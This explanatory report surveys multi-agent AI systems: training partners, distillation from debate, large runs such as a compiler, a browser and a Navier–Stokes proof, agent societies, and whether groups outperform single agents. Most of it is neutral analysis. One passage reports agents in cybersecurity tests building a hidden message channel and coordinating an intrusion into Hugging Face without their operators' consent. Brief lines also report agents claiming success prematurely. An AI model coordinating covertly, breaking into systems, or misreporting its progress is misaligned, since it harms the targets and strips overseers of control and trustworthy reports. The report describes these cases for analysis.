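Agents that train together may learn habits that work only with their training partners. A solver might learn to write "roughly" whenever it is unsure of a step, and its checker might learn to recalculate any step containing that word. The pair would do well, but a new checker would have no reason to treat the word as a warning. A researcher could measure this by pairing the trained solver with an unfamiliar checker and comparing the result with that of an untrained solver and the same checker.

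Wang and colleagues tested their agents only with the partners they had trained with. The six test sets were new to the agents, but all consisted of mathematics problems, so the results show transfer to new questions rather than to new kinds of work.

K2.6 has a feature called Claw Groups, in which the model assigns tasks to agents that may run any model and have their own tools and memory, and reassigns the work if one of them stalls. Moonshot says its marketing team uses the feature but gives no scores for it. Moonshot trained the lead agent with fixed copies of its own models, so good results with the swarm do not guarantee that the agent will judge the abilities of other companies' agents well.

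Some researchers train the subagents and leave the main agent fixed. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes search subagents that earn a reward when a fixed model answers correctly using the documents they found. This trains the subagents to help that particular model. They may also transfer to other models more easily than agents trained to converse, because other models can read the same documents. However, a model with different gaps in its knowledge would need different documents.

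### Teaching one model what a team does

If a team reasons better than its members, a developer can try to train one model on the team's work and then run that model alone. This is a form of distillation, in which a model learns from another system's output. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a large model, usually Qwen3-32B, debate each question. They kept solutions that reached the right answer, preferring those in which an agent corrected a mistake after criticism. They then trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on these solutions.

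In the simplest method, the student imitated the reasoning. A second method gave the student several different solutions to each problem. In the third and most reliable method, another model scored each step of the student's reasoning, and GRPO used those scores as rewards. Across 120 experiments, distillation improved a single agent by 4.8% on average. Luo and colleagues report that the student performed only slightly worse than the debating team, and it answers without a debate.

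The skill transferred only partly to new tasks. Average gains were 4% to 6% on the kind of data the students had trained on and 1% to 3% on other kinds of data. Gains were smallest on medical questions, probably because these depend more on facts than on long reasoning.

It is unclear how much the debate itself contributed. The teachers were much larger than the students, and a small model can learn from a large one's solutions even without debate. On GSM8K, a model that learned from its own attempts gained 0.99%, while AgentArk's best method gained 1.62%, so a model could get about three-fifths of the gain without a team or a larger teacher. Students also improved slightly when the solutions came from self-consistency, which involves no debate.

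With 10 or 20 copies debating instead of five, the 8-billion-weight student improved a little more, but the smallest student gained nothing and sometimes got worse. Luo and colleagues suggest the smallest model could not absorb the longer and more varied reasoning.

Distillation also suits some teams better than others. Debating agents all start with the same question, so one model can learn to raise and answer the objections itself. But much of a research swarm's value comes from running many searches at once and keeping their results in separate contexts, and changing one agent's weights does not let it do either.

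## What have large groups of agents achieved over long, open-ended runs?

In 2026, groups of 16 to about 10,000 agents wrote a working C compiler, built a rough web browser and solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These runs had a clear goal and some way to check progress. Agent societies without a fixed project have produced job roles, customs and religions, but prompts, human users and training data explain most of what observers reported. Very few runs of either kind included a comparison that could show whether the group was necessary.

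These are the main runs with a goal that software could check:

| Run | Agents | Duration | Cost | Human help | Single agent tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Anthropic) | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Wrote the tests, assigned some roles | None reported |
| Web browser (Cursor) | Hundreds, about 2,000 at the peak | One week for the main run | Millions of dollars, by an outside estimate | Revised the instructions between runs | Yes, but not with an equal budget |
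| Machine-learning research (AutoScientists) | 9 | Varied by task | More tokens than a single agent | Set the task | Yes, with equal computing for experiments |
| Navier–Stokes proof (OpenAI) | About 10,000 | 88 hours | Several million dollars | Chose the problem, moved agents, passed ideas between groups | None reported |

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write the compiler from scratch, without internet access. Whenever an agent finished a task, a script started a new session with an empty context. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions. With no lead agent, each agent picked the most obvious next task and claimed it by creating a text file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose again. The agents also left notes on progress and failed approaches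 for later sessions.

The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code. It can compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three types of processor, as well as several databases and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The agents could easily divide the work while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different test. They could no longer do this when they reached the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so using 16 agents was no better than using one.

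Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it failed, the test switched some of those files to GCC and ran again. If one of 64 selected files is miscompiled, halving the selection each time finds it in six more tests. Agents with different selections found different bugs, so they could work in parallel again. They still needed another search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

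The project therefore depended on a person who noticed that the agents were stuck and split one large task into many small ones, and on an existing compiler that could serve as a verifier.

The compiler has serious limits. The code it produces runs more slowly than code GCC produces with all optimizations switched off. It also relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that step exceeds 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to remove several limits but did not fully succeed. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

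Much of this result may be due to the model rather than the number of agents. Carlini had set the same challenge for earlier versions of Claude, and Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Carlini reports no run in which a single Opus 4.6 agent worked through the sessions one after another with the same notes and tests. Such a run would take at most 32 weeks if the 16 agents were busy throughout their two weeks, and probably less, because a single agent would have no teammates' fixes to overwrite.

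### Six ways to organize a browser project

Cursor, which makes a code editor, tried more arrangements before it found one that worked. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes how the project began with one agent and went through several failed designs:

| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| One agent with a detailed plan | It lost track of its work and kept announcing success too early |
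| Agents started by hand on separate parts | They could not communicate or comment on the project as a whole |
| Equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file | Twenty agents did the work of one to three |
| A planner, an executor, workers and a judge | Everyone waited for the slowest worker, and plans could not change mid-round |
| One executor that also planned continuously | It paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself and claimed to have finished |
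| Planners that create subplanners, with separate workers | Cursor kept this design |

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker takes one task, edits its own copy of the code and does not communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner a note describing its work, its findings and any remaining concerns.

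Cursor's agents, which had equal status, failed partly because they avoided difficult work. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that they made small, safe changes and that none took responsibility for hard problems. Carlini's agents also had equal status, but they built a compiler. One likely reason for the difference is that Cursor's agents all had to lock and update the same file, while Carlini's recorded each task claim in a separate file. Carlini's agents also had a test suite that they could use to find the next problem, and they used a newer model.

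Cursor also removed an agent whose job was to check and combine everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. It stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because one typing mistake could halt the project while many agents rushed to fix it. Lin found that when some errors were allowed, their number stayed small and steady, although a final clean-up was still necessary before release.

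In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin says that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, with about 300 on each machine. Nobody could steer them during a run. Cursor's figure of about 1,000 commits (saved changes) per hour is also a peak. A week at that rate would have produced 168,000 commits, but the project had nearly 30,000.

### What critics found in the browser

Cursor announced the browser with a short video but no instructions for building it. Two days later, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code did not compile, and that none of the last 100 commits examined compiled cleanly. Cursor's tolerance for errors partly explains these failures, but it also left outsiders without a working version to test.

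The browser did work in a limited way. A week after the criticism, Lin showed Willison pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were usable but slow to appear. JavaScript, the language that makes most pages interactive, was off because the agents had not finished support for it. They had also used an existing library for page layout, although the browser was supposed to be built from scratch. Lin had not told them which libraries they could use.

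The code of FastRender, the browser built by Cursor's AI agents, is hard to maintain. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the company sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. By the company's count, FastRender has more than three million lines of code. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, former Mozilla engineer Oliver Medhurst says that two other browser engines, Ladybird and Servo, do much more with about one million lines each.

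The critic who reported the compilation errors then used one agent to build a browser in three days and 20,000 lines of code. Willison (2026) found in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it displayed his blog almost perfectly, apart from a missing image. The browser used no outside Rust libraries, but it did use the operating system's software to draw text and images.

The smaller browser shows that displaying ordinary pages, the most visible part of Cursor's result, does not require hundreds of agents. It is not a fair control for Cursor's run, though, because a skilled programmer guided the agent throughout and the browser attempts far less. Cursor's run used an estimated 10 to 20 trillion tokens, according to The Register's *Cursor is better at marketing than coding*. That is roughly 5,000 to 9,000 times as many as the compiler used.

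Cursor also tried using a single agent. The first attempt, with Claude Opus 4.5, failed quickly. With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the system could build a simple browser without JavaScript, but Lin moved to a large group because a complete browser would have taken one agent too long. Speed is a good reason to use a team, but these attempts do not show which approach would have produced the better browser.

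### Nanobodies and machine-learning experiments

*The Virtual Lab of AI Agents Designs New SARS-CoV-2 Nanobodies* (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier biology project by a much smaller team. A language model played a principal investigator, three specialists and a critic, while a human researcher set the agenda for their meetings and gave feedback. The team set out to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, that bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

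The agents chose to modify four known nanobodies and combined three existing programs: one that suggests changes to a protein, one that predicts how the protein attaches to its target, and one that estimates how strongly it attaches. People then made and tested 92 of the designs in a laboratory. Two bound better to a recent variant and still bound to the original virus.

The laboratory comparison with the four starting nanobodies shows that some designs were improvements, but not whether the meetings helped, because the tests measured only the nanobodies. All the agents were copies of one model, so a single agent playing each role in turn might have chosen the same three programs.

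Gao and colleagues tested AutoScientists, a system of nine agents, against a better control: Autoresearch, a single agent with the same model and the same number of experiments. The nine agents discuss proposals in a shared forum before running an experiment, and they form new teams when progress stalls. In one task, each experiment trained a small language model for five minutes, and the score was the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of new text, so lower was better. Both systems started at 0.998. AutoScientists reached 0.978 after 34 experiments and Autoresearch after 65.

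In a second test, both systems started from a program that the team had already improved to 0.9777 and received the same list of failed ideas. The team reached 0.9730 in 93 experiments. It accepted seven improvements, six of which changed the program and one of which recalibrated the starting score. The single agent found no improvements in 100 experiments, mostly because it kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values.

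A protein task gives firmer evidence because Gao and colleagues ran each system three times. The agent team's predictions had an average correlation of 0.838 with the measured results, compared with 0.809 for the single agent's. The gap is several times larger than the reported uncertainty.

The team of agents used more tokens than the single agent, so the comparison is most useful to a laboratory whose experiments cost far more than its language models. It doesn't show whether a single agent would do as well if it could think longer before each experiment.

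Gao and colleagues also tested whether communication mattered. In one version, the agents could not comment on one another's proposals and results. In another, they worked independently, with neither comments nor a shared record:

| Task and measure | Full team | No comments | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that block a heart channel (AUROC) | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Communication between cells (odds ratio) | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
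| Drug binding to blood proteins (correlation) | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Language-model training (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

The full team did best on all four tasks, which is some evidence that its members gained from working together. But the independent agents lacked everything the second group lacked, as well as the shared record, so they should have done no better than that group. They did better on two tasks, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

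### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A singularity is a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The agents showed that this can happen even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Their proof settled a long-standing question and solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

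According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the run began with groups of agents working on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Different groups received different versions of each problem, so on Navier–Stokes some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth while others looked for a singularity. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours.

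That success made Navier–Stokes look like the best target. OpenAI's researchers moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new result. The researchers later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to turn the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

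Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. The cost for all the problems is also relevant, because OpenAI chose its main target only after seeing where the agents were making progress.

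The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. Even if messages averaged 1,000 tokens, they would have made up only about 2% of the agents' output. Most of the writing was therefore probably individual work, though one good idea in a message could have been decisive.

The agents had to work in parallel to finish in days, since a single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to produce 130 billion. But OpenAI reports no run with fewer agents, or with agents that could not exchange messages, so nobody knows how much of that text was needed for the proof.

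A much smaller project had come close to the same result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used several AI models to prove that fluids without friction can develop a singularity under a smooth force. Quanta Magazine reports that they also had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. Both projects relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed without AI.

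In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge posted the proof as computer code instead of a conventional paper, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof.

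Alpöge describes working for months with Claude as a single partner rather than with a large team of agents. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that had already worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the matching situation in the full problem. Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps. It could have called subagents along the way. The two problems are too different for a comparison of methods, but a major proof evidently does not require thousands of agents running for a few days with occasional guidance.

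Other proofs in 2026 cost far less than the Navier–Stokes run. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) notes that an early version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten problems, for less than $2,000 each, on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success.

The prompt for another proof, in July, called for as many as 64 parallel agents. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, it also required the model to spend at least eight hours before giving up. Either instruction could explain the model's success.

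### Agent societies without a project

Research on agent societies began with simulated towns. For *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, O'Brien and colleagues put 25 agents in a small virtual town for two simulated days. Each agent started with a paragraph about its job and relationships, kept a record of its experiences and used that record to plan. The researchers gave one agent the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 13 agents knew about the party, and five of the 12 invited agents attended.

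The idea of a Valentine's party came from a prompt, but the agents spread the news, made plans and met at the right time without further instructions, which was impressive in 2023. The experiment shows that information can spread through a group of agents. It gives little reason to think that they invented a custom, since the idea was supplied and language models are trained on many descriptions of Valentine's parties.

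*Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera, placed groups of up to about 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. In a village of 30, agents took up different jobs, such as farming and guarding. They specialized much less when the researchers removed the software that helped them consider what others were doing. This is good evidence that interaction influenced who did what, although the jobs themselves are familiar from human villages.

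The researchers supplied the starting points for Project Sid's laws and religion. They gave the agents a written constitution that included a tax, and instructed a few agents to campaign for or against the tax. They also prompted 20 agents to act as priests of a joke religion, which then spread to others. Altera acknowledges that models trained on human text cannot show how institutions such as democracy would arise from nothing.

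AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage started in April 2025, put agents in a real environment. The first four agents each had a computer and shared a group chat. Their first goal was to raise money for charity, and they raised about $2,000. People watching online could advise them in the chat, so the total does not measure what the agents could do without human help. The organizers also choose the goals, so AI Village is more a series of projects by a lasting group than a society that sets its own direction.

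Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon had about 1.5 million registered accounts. Posts about machine consciousness, hostility to humans and a lobster-themed religion drew worldwide attention. The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people owned those accounts, an average of roughly 88 each. The site had no reliable way to tell whether a post came from an agent acting on its own, an agent following its owner's instructions, or a person. Even an unprompted post about a machine religion may be imitation, because models learn from science fiction and online discussion.

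A security incident in July 2026 is a better example of agents organizing themselves. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents taking part in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. The agents found a hidden way to exchange messages, turned it into a message board and used it to coordinate an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Within days, one agent was assigning many of the tasks. Others recruited new members, and the group had mailboxes, rules for vetoing a plan and digital signatures.

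Nobody designed this organization, and the agents' operators did not want it, so prompts and human users explain much less here than on Moltbook. Training data can still explain its form, since programmers routinely use mailboxes, vetoes and signatures. The agents also had goals from their tests, which gave them a practical reason to cooperate that the residents of a simulated town lack.

### Does later work build on earlier work?

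A society of agents makes cumulative progress if its later members start from what earlier ones found and get further. More posts, papers or lines of code are not enough, because agents can produce them without using one another's results.

Measurements of Moltbook found little conversation or learning among its agents. Holtz's *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that in the site's first days, more than nine in ten comments received no reply and about a third of all messages were copies of others. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to the agents they interacted with.

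Asaria and colleagues designed Research City to make agents use earlier results. It has had about 10,000 agents in total. A few hundred of them lead research groups, which compete for a shared computing budget by writing proposals. Three judge agents score the proposals, and the groups that win funding write papers for others to read. A person called the mayor issues the calls for proposals and sets the budget but does not assign projects. Specialization is built into the system, since each group leader is assigned a role, such as taking risks, extending known results or checking other groups' work.

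The mayor asked the society to improve how language models are trained. An early group tried growth, which means starting a large model from a smaller trained one, and measured a small gain. Its paper did not settle whether the computation used to train the small model should count against the method. Another group then rebuilt the whole experiment and counted that computation. The grown model had 17% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than one trained from scratch. The group estimated that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less computation.

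Later work did answer a question from earlier work, but it is less clear that the answer is right. Several groups tested whether growth is still better when the small model's training is counted, and they did not all agree. No outside reviewers had checked the papers.

The mayor also gave the society a lot of help in building on its own results, by reading the groups' papers before writing each new call. Asaria and colleagues say they have not yet compared Research City with a central planner or an unorganized group on the same budget. They cite an earlier experiment with 16 agents, in which a similar structure produced findings that were better and more novel than those of independent agents.

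The second language-model test in AutoScientists began with the results of 50 earlier experiments. The team and the single agent had the same starting program and the same list of failures, but only the team found further improvements. Sharing a record was therefore not enough without new ideas, and the team proposed a wider range of ideas.

### The missing control

A successful run proves that a group of agents can do the job, but only a failure by the same model without a group would show that the group was necessary. The projects of 2026 usually used a new model, far more computation, better tests and more human attention, as well as more agents. Any of these could explain why they succeeded where earlier attempts had failed.

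For a project the size of the compiler, the right control is one agent with the same model, tests, notes and total number of tokens. It should start each session with a fresh context, as the team members did, and have as much time as it needs. If it produces an equally good compiler in 20 weeks, the team saved time but was not necessary for the result. If it stalls at a point the team passed, the team did more than save time.

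A better control for the Navier–Stokes run than a single agent would be 10,000 agents that have the same tools and token budget but cannot exchange messages, with Lean checking any proof they find. A single agent would need decades to use that budget. If one of the isolated agents succeeds, the run was a very large case of repeated sampling with a verifier. If they all fail and the connected group succeeds again, communication probably mattered. The researchers would have to treat both groups alike, since passing ideas between isolated agents by hand would connect them.

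Comparing a team with a single agent requires several runs of each, because long projects can succeed or fail by luck. Suppose each has an even chance of finishing a project. If each tries once, there is a one-in-four chance that the team will succeed and the single agent will fail, even though neither is better. If each tries five times, the chance that the team always succeeds and the single agent always fails is about one in 1,000. Five runs of each would cost many millions of dollars for the browser or the Navier–Stokes proof, but about $200,000 for the compiler.

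## Can a group do what none of its members can?

Groups of agents often finish work sooner than one agent. When the members are different models, at least one of them often correctly answers a question that the best member gets wrong. But the group usually struggles to identify the right answer, so in practice it may do no better than its best member. There is hardly any evidence that a group can solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone, no matter how long they worked.

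### Speed, coverage and new abilities

The most modest claim about groups is that they do more work in a given time. An experimenter can test this by timing a group and a single agent on the same work and checking that the results are equally good. The claim is well supported for tasks that divide easily. In Anthropic's web-search tests, for instance, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents took a fifth of the single agent's time and scored about the same.

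A stronger claim is that a group can do more kinds of task than any single member can. Testing this requires a broad set of tasks and a way to choose among the members' answers without an answer key. The group also has to beat its best member when that member makes as many attempts as the whole group.

The strongest claim is that a group can solve problems that no member could solve alone with any budget. Researchers cannot give an agent an unlimited budget, but they can raise its budget tenfold several times. If every member's success rate stayed at zero while the group succeeded repeatedly, that would be convincing evidence.

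A group made up of copies of one model could rarely do something that a single copy could not. An agent that can save notes and restart with an empty context could play every member in turn, storing each message until the recipient's turn. This would be very slow, but the agent could do the same reasoning. In the million-step puzzle run, for example, one agent could have cast all the votes this way.

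The claim is more plausible when the members have different knowledge or tools. If a problem requires a fact that only one model learned in training and a technique that only another has mastered, each model might never solve it alone.

The Navier–Stokes proof is the most impressive candidate for a new ability, but the use of a group wasn't the only thing that changed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the agents ran on an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI also let them run code and read a saved copy of the internet. The stronger model, the tools and the enormous amount of computation could each explain the success just as well as the group could.

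### Two models and a chooser

Suppose Models A and B each solve 60 of 100 tasks, and they have 40 of those in common. Each then solves 20 tasks that the other cannot, and 20 tasks defeat both. If both models solve b tasks, exactly one solves d tasks, and a chooser picks the right answer on a share q of those d disputed tasks, the pair solves

b + qd.

In this example, b and d are both 40. The right-hand column shows what happens if A is stronger than B but b and d stay the same:

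| Chooser | A and B solve 60 each | A solves 70, B solves 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80 | 80 |
| Right on three-quarters of disputed tasks | 70 | 70 |
| Random | 60 | 60 |
| Always picks A | 60 | 70 |

When the two models are equally accurate, a chooser that is right three times in four solves ten more tasks than either model alone. When the models are unequal, the same chooser does no better than A, which is right on 30 of the 40 disputed tasks by itself. B is right on the other ten, but a chooser has to be right more than three times in four to improve on A's score.

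The perfect chooser could score 80 even if the models had the same skills. A single model with a 60% chance of solving each task would solve 84% of tasks at least once in two independent attempts. Real models are more likely to repeat their successes and failures than independent attempts would be, so the experimenter has to run the best model twice and measure how much a perfect chooser would gain from the second attempt.

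Some systems use a router to pick one model for a task before any model has answered. This avoids running the others, but the router must choose based on the task alone. An agent that has to decide when to call a stronger model faces a similar problem, and Cognition's SWE-1.5 often misjudged when to do so.

### Different models or more answers from the best one?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made an influential case for mixing models in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. In their method, several models answer a question, later layers of models improve on the answers, and a final model combines the results. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with a reference model's, a mixture of open models scored 65.1% and GPT-4o scored 57.5%.

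That comparison was between many answers and one. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, kept the procedure but drew every answer from the best model in the mixture. This version, Self-MoA, scored 6.6 points higher than the mixture on AlpacaEval 2.0 and averaged 3.8% better on tests of knowledge, code and mathematics. Their explanation is that weaker models add variety but lower the average quality of the answers the final model has to combine.

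Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, reach a conclusion more favourable to mixing. They built teams from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and tested them on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, logic and commonsense questions. Some teams also gave each agent a persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. These are the results for voting:

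| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Accuracy at that size | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Different personas | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

In the main result, two diverse agents can match or beat 16 identical ones. But the score for identical agents is an average over three teams, one for each model. If the three models scored 50%, 65% and 80%, a mixed team could score 75%, beating their average of 65%, and still do worse than the best model alone.

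The two-agent result is also hard to credit to teamwork. If ties are broken at random, a pair of voters is exactly as accurate as the average of its members, as in the "Random" row above. The pair's lead must therefore have another cause. The pair may have left out the weakest model, the personas may have improved each agent's own answers, or the tie-break may have favoured right answers.

The results of one follow-up test suggest a problem with answer formats. On formal logic, identical GPT-5 mini agents scored between 0% and 6%, while agents with personas scored 35% to 55%. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A capable model that scores close to zero has more likely given answers that the software could not read, and the new prompts may have fixed that. Yang and colleagues instead take the difference as a sign that weaker systems gain more from diversity.

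The larger mixed teams are stronger evidence of a benefit, since their best score was 11 points higher than that of the teams of identical models. Personas alone added only half a point to the best score, so most of the benefit depended on using different models.

### Measuring diversity

Yang and colleagues also propose a measure of diversity that needs no answer key. Software turns each agent's reasoning into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that similar texts get similar lists. It compares every pair and calculates an effective number of channels, K\*, which ranges from 1 if all the texts point the same way to n if n texts have nothing in common. For two texts with a similarity of s, the calculation uses the shares (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2:

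K\* = 2ᴴ, where H = −Σ λ log₂ λ over the two shares λ.

With a similarity of 0.8, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and K\* is about 1.4.

On ARC, a set of school science questions, K\* did not consistently track accuracy. Giving agents personas raised K\* from 1.20 to 1.35 and accuracy by only 0.2 points, while mixing models raised K\* only to 1.25 but accuracy by 2.5 points. Agents told to act as different experts may write differently without drawing on different knowledge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that K\* measures variety of meaning, not useful information, and find that variety among the correct answers matters most.

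Their mathematical model has a similar weakness. It assumes that each new channel has the same chance, α, of revealing any missing piece of evidence. After K channels, the expected share of the original uncertainty that remains is at most (1 − α)ᴷ. If α is 0.5, three channels leave at most 12.5%. With enough channels, the group can solve anything, but only because the model assumes that every channel can reach every piece of evidence. The model therefore can't show whether a real group would solve a problem that none of its members can.

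### The unused knowledge in mixed teams

Pappu and colleagues tested teams in which GPT-5 worked with three other models. Averaged over five benchmarks, teams that discussed the questions without knowing which member was the expert scored 60.8%, while the best single model scored 63.8%. Choosing the best answer from the members on every question would have scored 73.9%, so the teams gained none of the ten points available above their best member.

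Part of that ten-point gap is luck. On GPQA Diamond, for example, each multiple-choice question has four options, so if four models guessed independently, at least one would be right 68% of the time. No method of choosing among their answers could identify a lucky guess from the reasoning given for it.

Humanity's Last Exam is a better test because most of its questions require a written answer. At least one member of the team was right on 47.5% of the questions, but the team scored only 36% even when the researchers told it which member had answered correctly. Failing to identify the right member was therefore only part of the problem, since the agents did not always follow that member even when told who it was.

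These models are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may be better at judging one another's answers, but they may also gain less from one another if each can already answer most of the questions.

### General ability from limited agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people routinely do. They suggest it may first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents that cover one another's gaps even though none of them is general.

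Their argument begins with the uneven abilities of current models, which can reason at PhD level on hard problems and then fail at easy ones. Developers make agents more specialised still by tuning the software around each one for a particular kind of work. Agents that can find and message one another could send each task to whichever is best at it, or divide the task if none can do all of it. Common communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make this easier.

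The change might be gradual, as the network gains skills one by one, or sudden, if someone introduces a much better way to divide work among existing agents. The network might not need a lead agent. People could do narrow jobs for it, such as physical work. Tomašev and colleagues would still call this a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

In one example, a group of agents prepares a financial report. A lead agent asks one agent to search for news and company filings, a second to extract the figures and a third to run code that analyses trends. The lead agent then writes the summary. The group can produce an analysis that no member could produce alone, but the agents differ mainly in their tools, and a developer could give all the tools to one agent. The example therefore shows how a group can make up for its members' missing tools, but not that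 it can reason in ways they can't.

Tomašev and colleagues propose identifying patchwork AGI by checking whether a network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. This is a sensible starting point, but the test should specify what the lone agent is given. In HiddenBench, no agent has enough facts to solve a task by itself, so any group that succeeds would pass the test, even though a single agent given all the facts did far better than the groups.

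The strongest support for the hypothesis comes from Jwalapuram and colleagues' experiment on investors' transactions hidden in long tables. GPT-5 agents scored nearly 40 points higher with an expert's division of the work than with majority voting, at a similar cost. A better arrangement of existing agents can therefore suddenly improve what they can do. However, a person designed that arrangement, and frameworks that designed their own gained little.

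The result on Humanity's Last Exam is the biggest problem for the patchwork hypothesis. The hypothesis depends on agents recognising which of them is best at a task, but those teams did slightly worse than their best member, even though the members together had many more right answers than that member alone. The gains from working in a group also shrink as models get stronger, which is a further problem because a single model may fill its own gaps before a network learns to cover them.

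Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that, given enough computing power, collective intelligence may grow with the number of agents and the density of their interactions. They point out that agents can exchange messages very quickly and that one coordinator could deal with every member directly. So far, experiments give little support to this part of the argument. On CooperBench's coding tasks, for example, success fell by more than half when teams grew from two agents to four.

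Comparisons with people don't settle the question either. Human institutions solve problems that no individual could, and some researchers expect the same of AI agents. In reply, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that agents will be collectively stupid. Agent teams have already corrected some of their members' mistakes and spread others.

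### Faster answers or harder problems?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that swarms of agents will bring dramatic gains. He accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but argues that they do much less to help AI solve harder problems. On hard problems, the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He concludes that even billions of copies of today's models are unlikely to keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents become much better at dividing them up.

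This argument is mainly about copies, while the patchwork hypothesis is mainly about agents with different skills. Both could be right if mixed groups keep improving after groups of copies have stopped.

Naam compares curves from experiments with those assumed in forecasts of very rapid AI progress, and extends both to a billion agents. At that scale, the result depends more on the shape of the curve than on the data. If the gain from one agent to ten counts as one unit, the total gain at a billion agents is nine units if every tenfold increase adds the same amount, but about 14,600 if performance grows with the square root of the number of agents. Experiments with at most a few hundred agents can't reliably show which curve holds at a billion. Naam also says there is less experimental data than one would like and plans to revise the conclusion as more arrives.

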